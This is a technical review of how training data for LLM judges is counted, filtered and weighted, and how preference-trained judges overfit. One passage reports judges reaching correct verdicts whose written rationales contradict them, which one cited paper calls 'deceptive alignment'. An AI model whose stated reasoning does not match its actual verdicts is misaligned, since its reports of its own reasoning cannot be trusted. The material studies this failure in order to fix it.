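A judge's calibration, meaning how closely its scores match the reference scores, can also keep improving after its accuracy levels off. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports this for a judge trained on 262,834 examples with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled outputs with their group average. A developer who uses the scores themselves, for example to discard answers below a threshold, could still benefit from the later training.

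### Counting pairs and counting prompts

Published dataset sizes are also counted in different units. Yu and colleagues report that RISE-Judge used 2% to 40% as much data as other judges, but they compare its SFT examples and judgement pairs with other judges' datasets, including the 80,000 labelled response pairs used for Con-J. One response pair can yield many judgement pairs or none.

In EvalPlanner, one response pair can produce many judgement pairs. For each response pair, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times with the responses in each order. The four judgements for one plan and one order can form at most four pairs of a correct and an incorrect judgement. A response pair can therefore produce up to 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 judgement pairs, and the 5,000 response pairs in the first round could produce up to 200,000.

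Showing each pair in both orders has a smaller effect of the same kind. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a judge of creative writing on 21,000 pairs of stories, which made 42,000 examples with both orders included. The second order helps teach the judge that position is irrelevant, but it adds no new stories or human preferences.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much repeated prompts are worth:

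effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of pairs, m is the average number of pairs per prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between pairs that share a prompt. Every pair counts fully if ρ is 0, and only the number of prompts counts if ρ is 1. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only an analogy for training. Nobody has measured ρ for these datasets.

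Together AI's 5,407 pairs covered 1,498 prompts, or about 3.6 pairs per prompt. With ρ = 0.5, they would be worth about 2,350 independent pairs. EvalPlanner's 200,000 possible judgement pairs, drawn from 5,000 cases, would be worth about 9,800. Sampling more judgements of those cases could never raise that figure above 10,000, because the effective number of pairs approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ. The accuracy curve will therefore flatten sooner when the added pairs come from the same cases than when they come from new prompts, even if the total number of pairs is the same.

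## Choosing, filtering and weighting the training examples

Developers can also improve a training set without enlarging it, by correcting or dropping some examples and giving others more weight. Each operation deals with a different kind of error:

| Operation | Problem in the data | What the judge may learn if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Checking labels | the label names the worse answer | to prefer the worse answer |
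| Balancing order and length | the better answer usually comes first, or is usually longer | to choose by position or length |
| Removing contradictory rationales | the rationale supports one answer and the verdict names the other | to give verdicts that ignore the reasoning |
| Selecting by difficulty | the case is trivial, or too hard for this judge | nothing, or an accidental feature of the example |
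| Matching the data to the intended use | the training cases differ from the ones the judge will meet | skills that don't carry over |

Choosing, filtering and weighting examples can work against each other. For instance, a strong model that checks the labels tends to remove correctly labelled cases that are hard for it, and a judge could learn a lot from those cases.

### Labels, order and length

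A common label check, which RISE-Judge used for its SFT data, keeps a response pair only if a strong model picks the labelled answer in both orders. This catches verdicts that depend on position, but not consistent mistakes. If the checking model favours answer B in the train example because it shows its steps, it will pick B in both orders, and the check will discard a correctly labelled pair. Checking still matters in large collections, since the 12 million unchecked pairs in the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment brought no improvement.

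The order of the two answers is easy to balance, because every pair can appear once in each order. Swapping them does not change which answer is longer, so a length pattern has to be removed another way. Suppose the longer answer wins in 700 of 1,000 pairs. A developer could keep all 300 pairs in which the shorter answer wins and a random 300 of the other 700, discarding 400. Alternatively, the developer could keep all 1,000 pairs and give each of the 700 a weight of 0.43, which has the same effect on average.

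*FairJudge* describes a DPO stage aimed at this kind of error. The developers changed the order, length or formatting of the answers and trained the judge to prefer judgements that ignored the change. Without this stage, agreement with human labels fell from 76.8% to 75.7%, and agreement on their own benchmark of about 1,000 cases fell from 71.5% to 68.2%. The stage seems to help, but this comparison doesn't show how often a verdict changed with the order or length of the answers.

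### Selene Mini's training set

Atla's 8-billion-parameter judge, Selene Mini, is a good example of a long curation pipeline. According to *Atla Selene Mini*, the company built the training set as follows:

1. It collected public datasets of comparisons, ratings and yes-or-no classifications. It left out older ones, because weaker models had often written their synthetic data, and removed duplicates and empty entries.
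2. It scored the examples in four of the largest datasets with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, and dropped those below a threshold.
3. It put the answers in each response pair in random order.
4. It gave each case two verdicts, the labelled one and a wrong one. For a rating, the wrong score was at least two points away, so a correct score of 2 was matched with a 4 or a 5.
5. A language model wrote a rationale arguing for each verdict. The judgement with the labelled verdict became the chosen output and the other the rejected one.
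6. Another prompted model looked for chosen judgements whose rationale and verdict disagreed, and Atla removed them.
7. Atla trained a judge on each dataset separately to decide whether the dataset should stay in the mixture.

In one example, a novelist asks for help with a humorous author's note, and the response is a flat paragraph that admits to not knowing how to be funny. The correct score for humour is 1. The chosen rationale calls the response bland, while the rejected one praises it for "incorporating humor into the author's note" and gives it a 3.

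Like Con-J's hints, asking a model to write rationales for given scores yields a pair for every case, but the model is given the score before it writes the reasoning. The rejected score is also never just one point off, so the pairs don't teach the judge to tell a 3 from a 4, although many real disagreements about ratings are that small.

Atla found that the rationale and the verdict disagreed in 23.7% of rejected judgements and 0.8% of chosen ones. A likely reason is that a model asked to defend a wrong verdict often argues for the right one. Atla filtered out only the contradictory chosen judgements. About 70% of the training pairs included rationales, so if the 23.7% rate held across all of those, about 96,000 pairs had a contradictory rejected judgement.

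Rejected judgements whose verdicts contradict their reasoning could do harm. In the train example, such a judgement would correctly explain that the journey takes 1 hour 35 minutes and then end with "B is better". DPO lowers the probability of the whole text, including the correct arithmetic. But the pair could also be useful. The chosen judgement makes much the same argument and ends with "A is better", so the clearest difference between the two is whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. The finished judge contradicted itself in only about 0.1% of 3,000 evaluations. Atla didn't train a version without the contradictory rejected judgements, so it's unclear whether they contributed to this low rate.

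Atla tested the reward-model filter fairly, by comparing judges trained on, for example, 20,000 examples chosen by ArmoRM and 20,000 chosen at random from the same dataset. Filtering helped a lot on some datasets and much less on others, so Atla applied it selectively. This is sensible, but choosing datasets and thresholds by their results on a test set also selects some that scored well by chance, and the risk grows with the number of options tried.

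Even after filtering, Selene Mini's training set held 577,000 examples from 16 datasets, so a curated dataset isn't necessarily small. The most similar judge, the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge, started from the same Llama model and was trained on 680,000 pairs. Averaged over three types of task, Selene Mini scored 0.756, SFR-Judge 0.749 and the starting model 0.660. Careful curation may explain Selene Mini's small lead, but the two judges also differ in their source datasets and in how their developers made the rationales. On one benchmark of long answers, both judges scored about four points below the starting model.

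### Whether difficult pairs do harm

A pair can have a correct label and still be a bad training example if the model can't learn what makes one output better. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this for DPO on response pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split a preference dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times and defined each pair's difficulty as its average loss across the three models that had not trained on it. High difficulty means that training on other pairs did little to make the model favour the chosen answer, or even made it favour the rejected one.

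They then trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, ordering the pairs from easiest to hardest. On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test, Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.9%, compared with 12.5% after DPO on the full dataset. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 25.3% and 15.5%. Some of the gain came from longer answers, which tend to score higher on the test, but most of it remained in the length-corrected score.

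Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, keeping 64% of the pairs worked best for a 3-billion-parameter model and keeping 81% worked best for a 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation, since a mislabelled pair would also have a high loss. Gao and colleagues argue against this because performance still dropped when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. That test is weak because, if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would correct the 30% but make the other 70% wrong. In a better test, they reversed only the labels that ArmoRM disagreed with, and Mistral's win rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%. Mislabelling therefore probably doesn't account for most of the effect, unless ArmoRM makes the same labelling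 errors.

RISE-Judge seems to contradict this finding, because it gained about five points from DPO on cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently. But those cases were difficult for GPT-4o, and sampling then removed most of the ones far beyond the model being trained, along with most of those it found trivial. This is because a case yields a judgement pair only if the model's six attempts include both a right and a wrong verdict. Hints and assigned verdicts produce a pair for every case, however hard. If overly difficult pairs harm judges too, Con-J and Selene Mini are more at risk than RISE-Judge.

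Qin and colleagues had untrained Qwen3 models compare programs eight times for each training problem and counted the problems on which all eight judgements were right or all eight were wrong. These problems give a judge little or nothing to learn from. They made up 38% of the easy problems for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 64% for the 4-billion one and 70% for the 8-billion one. Among medium and hard problems, the share levelled off at 43 to 45% from the 4-billion-parameter model upwards. A stronger judge therefore needs harder cases, and a difficulty filter that suits one starting model may not suit another.

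### Active selection against random choice

Active selection uses the current model to decide which examples are worth labelling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with picking pairs at random in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new answers during training, a judge or reward model labels pairs of them, and DPO trains on those pairs. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then picked the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward.

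The experiments used 10,000 examples from each dataset, four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, labeller and model. With GPT-5 as the labeller, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on randomly selected examples and 49.0% after training on actively selected ones. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

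Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may at least prevent collapse, in which a model's general abilities deteriorate during training. In one harmlessness experiment, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks with random selection and none with active selection. But in an instruction-following experiment, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. For both losses, the standard deviation over the three runs was larger than the average loss, so a single collapsed run could explain each.

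The result may reflect this particular method more than active selection in general. A large gap in implicit reward means the model already separates the two answers clearly. If the label agrees with the model, DPO gives the pair a low weight, so the method may have used much of its labelling budget on pairs from which the model had little left to learn. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one strategy, and that methods that select for variety might do better.

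Both sets of experiments trained policies that answer users, so their numbers don't transfer to judges. Longer output alone can raise a chatbot's win rate but not a judge's accuracy. It also takes less extra computation to find where a judge is uncertain, because developers usually sample several judgements of each case anyway and can see whether the verdicts differ. Keeping only the cases with mixed verdicts is a simple form of active selection.

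The lesson about controls still applies. Researchers should compare a selected subset with a random subset of the same size, as Atla did in its filtering test, and count any extra computing time against the selection method. Gao and colleagues had to train six additional models to rank their pairs. For a judge trained on a few thousand cases, that computing power could instead be used for several training runs with different seeds.

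### JURIST: weighting old data with a small recent set

Developers often have a large set of old training data but only a small set that resembles what the judge will evaluate. To train JURIST, a judge that selects the best of several programs, Qin and colleagues used the small set to weight each part of the large one.

The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with release dates. The older set contains problems from before August 2024 and programs written by two fairly weak models. The small set contains problems from the next six months and programs written by two stronger models. The 131 test problems are newer still. Hard problems make up 23% of the older set, 28% of the small set and 47% of the test set. Unit tests show which programs work, so nobody has to label them by hand.

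Training alternates between two steps. The first is an ordinary update on the older data,

θ′ = θ − η × Σ αᵢgᵢ,

where θ stands for the judge's parameters, η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and αᵢ is that example's weight. The second step measures the updated judge's loss on the small set and changes the weights to reduce it. If g is the gradient of that loss, raising αᵢ slightly changes the loss at the rate

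−η × (gᵢ · g).

This leaves out the rescaling that the optimiser applies. A positive dot product means that learning from example i also improves the judge on the small set, so the example's weight goes up. Suppose the judge had only two parameters and g were (1, 0). An older example with the gradient (2, 1) would have a dot product of 2 and gain weight, while one with the gradient (−1, 3) would have −1 and lose weight.

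An example the judge has already mastered has a gradient near zero, so a weight specific to that example hardly changes. In the version that Qin and colleagues tested most thoroughly, all examples from the same website and difficulty level share one weight, for six weights in total. Learning these weights lengthened training from 13.3 to 16 hours.

The team compared this with simpler uses of the same data. All the judges have 1.7 billion parameters, and all but the SFT-only judge were trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The figures are averages over ten evaluation runs.

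| Use of the data | Accuracy on Hard problems | Hard problems solved, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Older set, equal weights | 69.0% | 42.1 |
| Small set alone | 66.7% | 40.7 |
| Both sets pooled | 67.7% | 41.3 |
| SFT on 442 pairs of programs by the stronger models | 65.9% | 40.2 |
| Older set, cut down to match the small set's mix | 66.9% | 40.8 |
| Older set, weights learned from the small set | 71.6% | 43.7 |

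Compared with training on the older data, training on the small set alone lowered the score on the 61 Hard problems by 2.3 points (1.4 problems), and using that set to weight the training examples raised the score by 2.6 points (1.6 problems). The judge's choice could affect only about 24 of those problems.

Qin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008 for the gain on Hard problems. The test compares ten evaluation runs of two finished judges, so it accounts for randomness in their verdicts but not for variation between training runs or sets of problems. The small set may also have done badly because training ran too long. The team trained its models for 20,000 steps, which on a few hundred pairs means going through them dozens of times.

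In the reported headline result, JURIST and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 73.8% on Hard problems, but JURIST cost $0.23 per evaluation and Claude cost $106. That score is 45 of 61 problems in a single evaluation run, slightly above JURIST's average of 43.7. Over the whole test, Claude got 113 problems right and JURIST 111. With such a large saving, JURIST would be attractive even if it were a little worse.

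The team also tried weighting with DPO, KTO and ORPO, this time on a 14-billion-parameter judge. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 131, with the number of Hard problems solved out of 61 in brackets.

| Weights | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 107 (40) | 109 (41) | 107 (40) |
| One for each website and difficulty level | 109 (41) | 109 (42) | 108 (42) |
| One for each example | 108 (40) | 110 (43) | 109 (43) |
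| Calculated from each example's loss | 109 (42) | 110 (42) | 109 (41) |

Weighting never reduced the score, but it added at most two problems overall and at most three Hard ones. Each judge had only one evaluation run, so a difference of one or two problems could easily be chance. The consistent direction is mildly encouraging, but the nine comparisons aren't independent, because the three for each loss share one equal-weight baseline and all the judges chose among the same programs.

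It's also unclear how closely the small set must match the intended use. When Qin and colleagues replaced it with problems from another benchmark, BigCodeBench, average accuracy over programs from four models fell from 58.0% to 57.4%, or about three selections out of 524, and accuracy on Hard problems didn't change. Much of the benefit may therefore come from harder problems and stronger programs in general, which would help developers who can't get recent examples from their own application.

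### Counterfactual pairs for small judges

Filtering and weighting can only use examples that already exist. If no two answers in a dataset differ mainly in the feature that decides the label, a developer may have to write such a pair. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026) for judges that decide whether a single answer meets one criterion, such as being factually correct or containing nothing criminal.

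For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. In the train example, a correct "1 hour 35 minutes" might be paired with an otherwise identical answer that is off by ten minutes. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two answers in both orders. The team kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed with the original label, and otherwise had the new answer rewritten, up to a fixed number of times.

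The method resembles the use of altered instructions in Self-Taught Evaluators, but a separate model checks every pair, and each pair targets one written criterion instead of general quality. The team trained a separate Qwen3-8B judge with LoRA for each of six criteria, using the original single answers and the new pairs in both orders. It tested the judges only on single answers. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, averaged over the six criteria.

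| Training data | Examples per criterion | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.5 |
| Single answers | 792 to 1,400 | 87.9 |
| Pairs only | 746 to 1,284 | 75.9 |
| Single answers and pairs | 1,538 to 2,684 | 90.4 |

About a thousand labelled examples were enough to produce most of the improvement, and the counterfactual pairs added 2.5 points. The gain ranged from 0.9 points on harmful content to 4.7 on hallucination. Training on pairs alone barely helped, so learning to compare two answers did little to improve a judge that has to assess one answer at a time.

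The experiment leaves some doubt about why the pairs helped, because they nearly doubled both the training data and, with four passes in each case, the number of updates. A fairer control would add each new answer as a separate example with its own label, to show whether the pairing matters or just the extra answers. The scores are averages over ten evaluation runs, but each judge comes from a single training run.

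The gain of about three points in factual correctness has a more specific weakness. The data come from TruthfulQA, where each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and the team split the answers randomly between training and test sets. A question's correct answer could therefore be in the training set while its incorrect answer was in the test set. The method would then generate a new incorrect answer for training, which might well contain the same misconception as the test answer.

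The pairs aren't always as closely matched as the idea requires. In the paper's example, a user asks how to pickpocket a stranger. One answer gives two sentences of advice, and its counterfactual is a polite refusal with an offer to discuss personal safety. The two differ in length, tone and wording as well as in safety, so a judge could tell them apart by the phrase "I cannot".

Zangooei and colleagues used only SFT and did not test DPO or GRPO. They suggest that each accepted pair could serve directly as a DPO pair, with the answer that meets the criterion as the chosen output. But that would be a response pair, which trains a model to write such answers rather than judge them. Closely matched answers might be a good source of judgement pairs, because a small judge would probably judge some of them correctly and others incorrectly, producing the mixed verdicts that DPO needs.

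## How a preference-trained judge overfits

A judge trained on preference pairs can improve on every training measure without becoming a better judge. This can happen in three ways:

- **Memorisation.** The judge learns to recognise individual training pairs. On the train question, it learns which of two particular texts was the chosen one, but not how to check a journey time.
- **Shortcut learning.** The judge learns a rule that fits the labels without being the reason for them, such as picking the shorter answer. It will also do well on held-out pairs that share the pattern.
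- **Better verdicts without better reasoning.** The judge picks the right answer more often, but its rationales give bad reasons or even argue for the other answer.

Held-out accuracy can reveal memorisation, but it can miss problems with shortcuts and reasoning. Most of the memorisation experiments involved training policies, the models that answer users, so their numbers may not apply to judges. The main experiments on shortcuts and reasoning involved training judges.

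### Why the margin keeps growing

Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so even a disputed preference looks unanimous. Only an infinite difference in reward can fit a unanimous preference, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy then gives the losing output zero probability, whatever the value of β. If the label came from a minority of people, the losing output is the one most people prefer.

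Beta, which is meant to limit drift from the reference model, cannot bound that drift when the reward is infinite, because the formula for the optimal judge only divides the reward by β, and the result is infinite for any β. Beta does affect how fast the judge drifts. In the simplest case, where one pair's gap can move freely and the learning rate is constant, every tenfold increase in the number of updates eventually adds about 2.3 to the margin. That widens the gap in log-probability changes by about 23 with β = 0.1 and 4.6 with β = 0.5. A larger β or stopping earlier therefore limits the drift in practice.

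*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), a theoretical paper, shows that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that a large β introduces high bias because it keeps the model too close to its starting point.

A judge trained on judgement pairs overfits to the text around the verdict. Once it has learned what correct judgements have in common, it can still widen the margin between chosen and rejected judgements by using details of individual pairs, such as a phrase in a rejected rationale. Certainty about the verdict itself isn't a problem, since "A is better" is correct every time.

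Wrong labels make overfitting worse. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, and the judge has reached a margin of 2 on the correctly labelled pairs and −2 on the mislabelled ones. The DPO gradient then gives each correctly labelled pair a weight of 0.12 and each mislabelled pair a weight of 0.88. The mislabelled tenth of the data therefore supplies 45% of the total weight, and much of the training from then on consists of memorising errors.

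### IPO's finite target

IPO replaces DPO's unbounded margin with a target gap of 1/(2β), so β again controls how far the judge moves, even with one label per pair. Consider a judge that can write only two judgements and starts out equally likely to write either. Under DPO, the best solution is to write the preferred one 100% of the time at any β. Under IPO, it is to write the preferred one 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1, 73% with β = 0.5 and 62% with β = 1.

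Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three possible outputs, labelling each pair once. At every β they tried, DPO ended up always producing the output that had won both its comparisons. IPO stayed closer to the reference model as β increased. They acknowledge that IPO still needs testing on language models. Neither Atla nor Qin and colleagues included IPO when they compared losses on judges, so the case for using it on judges is still theoretical.

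Wrong labels are still a problem with IPO. Its squared error grows with the distance from the target, so a mislabelled pair that the judge ranks against its label affects training more than a pair it has already fitted.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities but not how far each probability drifts from its value under the reference model. Both outputs can therefore become much less likely while the ratio stays exactly on target.

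### Likelihood displacement

DPO has the same weakness. Suppose the chosen judgement starts with a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one with −21, and training takes them to −24 and −34:

- change in the chosen judgement: −4
- change in the rejected judgement: −13
- margin with β = 0.1: 0.1 × (−4 + 13) = 0.9
- loss: −log sigmoid(0.9) = 0.34

The loss has halved from 0.69, although the chosen judgement is now about 55 times less likely. If the rejected judgement's log-probability had fallen only to −30, the gap would be 5 and the IPO loss would be zero, but the chosen judgement would be just as unlikely.

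*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so any probability the chosen judgement loses must go to other texts. This does no harm if it goes to other judgements that end in "A is better" for good reasons, but if it goes to judgements that end in "B is better", training has made the judge more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

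Razin and colleagues trained policies. In their simplest experiments, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked it to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

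Similarity between the two outputs explains much of this. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its internal state and a vector for that word. Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (1, −2) for "Yes". If "No" is the preferred output and "Never" the rejected one, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1). The subtraction removes what the two words share, which is most of their meaning. One unit of movement changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most.

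For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states as it processes the chosen output, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement, and removing them prevented the fall in refusals.

Judgement pairs may be especially prone to displacement because both judgements discuss the same two answers in the same format, and often the same model wrote them. But SFR-Judge did better when one model wrote both judgements than when a weaker model wrote the rejected ones. Removing the most similar pairs, as Razin and colleagues' filter does, could therefore discard some of the most useful ones. They did not test the filter on judges.

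If two judgements are identical up to the verdict, preference training can do less harm, because the probability that leaves "B" can go only to "A" or to something that isn't a valid verdict. Razin and colleagues saw the second kind of shift when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, while variants such as lower-case "yes" became more likely. A person would understand such a verdict, but a strict program might reject it.

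Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained policies on one pair and found no displacement. The chosen output became more likely, the rejected one less likely, and unrelated outputs hardly changed. With many pairs, many chosen outputs became less likely, because an update for one pair also affects texts with related meanings. Kim and colleagues took only one training step, whereas Razin and colleagues tracked the largest fall in likelihood over a whole run, which may explain why the single-pair result seems to contradict theirs.

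Con-J shows that displacement can occur in a judge without ruining its accuracy. Its chosen judgements became much less likely during training on Math, yet its accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0%. This is possible because accuracy depends on the total probability of all the judgements that end in the right verdict. A judgement with a log-probability of −20 has about a two-in-a-billion chance of appearing word for word, so losing it barely changes that total.

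### What a likelihood term changes

Adding an SFT term for the chosen judgement penalises displacement. In the example above, with a 40-token judgement and α = 1, this term rises from 20/40 = 0.50 to 24/40 = 0.60. But the DPO loss falls by 0.35, so the total loss still falls, from 1.19 to 0.94. The total would rise only if α exceeded 3.5.

The term still helps because it separates two solutions that have the same loss under plain DPO. Leaving the chosen judgement at −20 and lowering the rejected one to −30 also gives a margin of 0.9, but the total loss is 0.84 instead of 0.94.

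The evidence on policies is mixed. The term improved Pang and colleagues' maths solver by 11 points, but Razin and colleagues found it less effective than removing similar pairs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* constructs a theoretical case where DPO fails with or without the term.

### Repeated epochs

Each further pass through a small dataset makes the model more likely to memorise it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) measured this on a policy. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare its summaries of 512 new posts with those of the original model. They also tested two alternative losses designed to limit overfitting, χPO and their own SquaredPO. The table gives the trained model's win rate in percent.

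| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

After four epochs of DPO, the model lost to its untrained version about two-thirds of the time. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

SquaredPO divides β by the ratio of an output's current probability to its original one, so an output that becomes less likely has a larger effective β. If the chosen output's log-probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls by 2, the margin with β = 0.1 is 0.2 under DPO and 1.5 under SquaredPO. The pair loses its influence much sooner under SquaredPO, so it pushes the model to drift less. But SquaredPO's advantage here is mainly that it did no damage, because its win rate never rose meaningfully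 above 50%.

The DPO result comes from one model and one dataset, with β = 0.01. Judges are usually trained with β = 0.1, which gives the same margin from a tenth of the gap, so they may overfit more slowly. Sun and colleagues trained their judges for three epochs on about 8,000 pairs with β = 0.1, after an SFT stage. DPO raised consistent accuracy on about 2,000 held-out comparisons from 54.1% to 60.0% for the Llama judge and from 53.8% to 62.9% for the Qwen judge. Three epochs clearly did not ruin the judges, but without results for the first and second epochs, we can't tell whether their accuracy had peaked earlier.

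Two smaller findings on policies also suggest caution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO did worse when training continued beyond 100,000 samples to the full dataset. It suggests overfitting to the prompts as a possible cause but doesn't test this. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small sonnet-writing model gained 0.28 points on a text-overlap score after DPO on 65 pairs, each with a different prompt. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, it performed best before DPO began. The differences are tiny, but they fit the idea that extra pairs from the same prompts add little new information and give the model more opportunity to memorise.

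### Shortcuts that fit the labels

Ye and colleagues tested shortcut learning directly by planting shortcuts in Con-J's training data. They used maths problems on which the preferred answer was correct and the other one wrong, so style should have been irrelevant. They then altered a share of the training pairs in one of two ways:

- **Format bias:** GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in a more conversational style and the wrong one in a more formal style.
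- **Length bias:** GPT-4o rephrased the correct answer and added the repetition to its end, which made it longer without adding information.

The researchers trained three kinds of judge on the altered data: Con-J with rationales, Con-J with verdicts alone, and a scalar reward model. One test set contained unaltered pairs, and the other reversed the pattern, so the conversational or longer answer was now wrong. A judge that had learned the shortcut would fail on the reversed set.

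Con-J with rationales resisted the biases best. On the reversed set, it was significantly more accurate than the verdict-only version once more than 20% of the training pairs had the format bias, or more than 33% had the length bias. It also beat the scalar model when the training data was biased. The two versions of Con-J were about equally accurate on the unaltered test set, so the difference between them would not have shown up on that set alone.

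When Ye and colleagues altered every training pair, all the judges scored over 99% on the biased training data. The labels then fitted "pick the correct answer" and "pick the longer answer" equally well, so any remaining resistance to the bias had to come from what the starting model had already learned. Ye and colleagues argue that a generative judge retains more of this learning because it has no newly initialised output layer, and that rationales add a second training target that the bias affects less.

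This is plausible for maths, where a rationale can point to a specific error. But if a chosen rationale praises the longer answer for being thorough, training on it reinforces the shortcut. Creative writing would be a harder test, because style is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. The experiment also used one base model and deliberately strong biases, although shortcuts in real data can be strong too, as Mukherjee and Sitaram found with answer length on LLMBar.

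A judge can also learn a wrong rule when every label is right. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three outputs, a₁, a₂ and a₃, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the outputs probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the training comparisons are between a₁ and a₃. DPO raises θ to favour a₁ over a₃, which also makes a₂, the best output, less likely. With β = 10, the probability of a₂ falls from 33% to 30%.

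More data of the same kind would not help, because the problem comes from the policy's limited flexibility and the uneven mix of comparisons. IPO would also raise θ on these comparisons. The effect should be weaker in a real judge, which has far more than one parameter, but the example is a reason not to let one kind of comparison dominate a small dataset.

### Better verdicts without better reasoning

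Ye and colleagues saved five versions of Con-J, trained on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 50,000 judgement pairs. GPT-4o rated each version's rationales from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with the verdict. As the judges became more accurate, their rationales became more correct but less consistent with their verdicts.

In one example, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three. Answer 1 says they need 700 metres a day for the last two, and Answer 2 gives the correct figure of 475. Con-J picked Answer 2, but its rationale called Answer 1 "straightforward and accurate". Something in the model evidently favoured the right answer, but it didn't appear in the written reasoning.

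Ye and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts improved faster than its rationales because the labels concern only the verdict. When a judgement's verdict is right, DPO raises the probability of the whole judgement, including any bad reasoning in it. A scalar model can't show this failure because it writes no reasoning.

The ratings have weaknesses. Ye and colleagues left out every question on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. GPT-4o's marks can also be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, the task was to find the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. Con-J correctly picked 13 July, but the paper lists the verdict as incorrect and GPT-4o gave the rationale 2 out of 5.

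In another test, the untrained model judged more accurately when it could read the trained judges' rationales, and rationales from better judges helped more. This suggests that the rationales contain useful information, but the untrained model may just have worked out the trained judge's verdict from the rationale and copied it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by a team at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, found a similar decline. When training rewarded only correct verdicts, judges' reasons came to match people's reasons less closely. Rewarding the reasons as well reversed the decline and raised accuracy by an average of 5% on two benchmarks. The paper calls right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is hiding its real goals. The results don't require that explanation, because training that ignores the reasons doesn't reward a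 judge for improving them.

Sun and colleagues dealt with the problem inside DPO. When every sampled judgement of a case had the right verdict, they paired the one with the best rationale with the one with the worst. Their score for a rationale combines three marks between 0 and 1:

quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

Soundness measures whether the rationale's claims are true and follow from the evidence, coverage measures whether it mentions the important differences, and decision support measures whether its argument leads to the verdict. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A is 6.62 hours, and answer B is about five minutes because of a conversion error. Both judgements prefer A, but one calls B's five minutes "factually correct". That judgement scores 0.232 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1 for decision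 support, which gives a quality of 0.49. The other identifies the conversion error and has a quality of 0.98, so DPO can train on the difference even though the verdicts agree.

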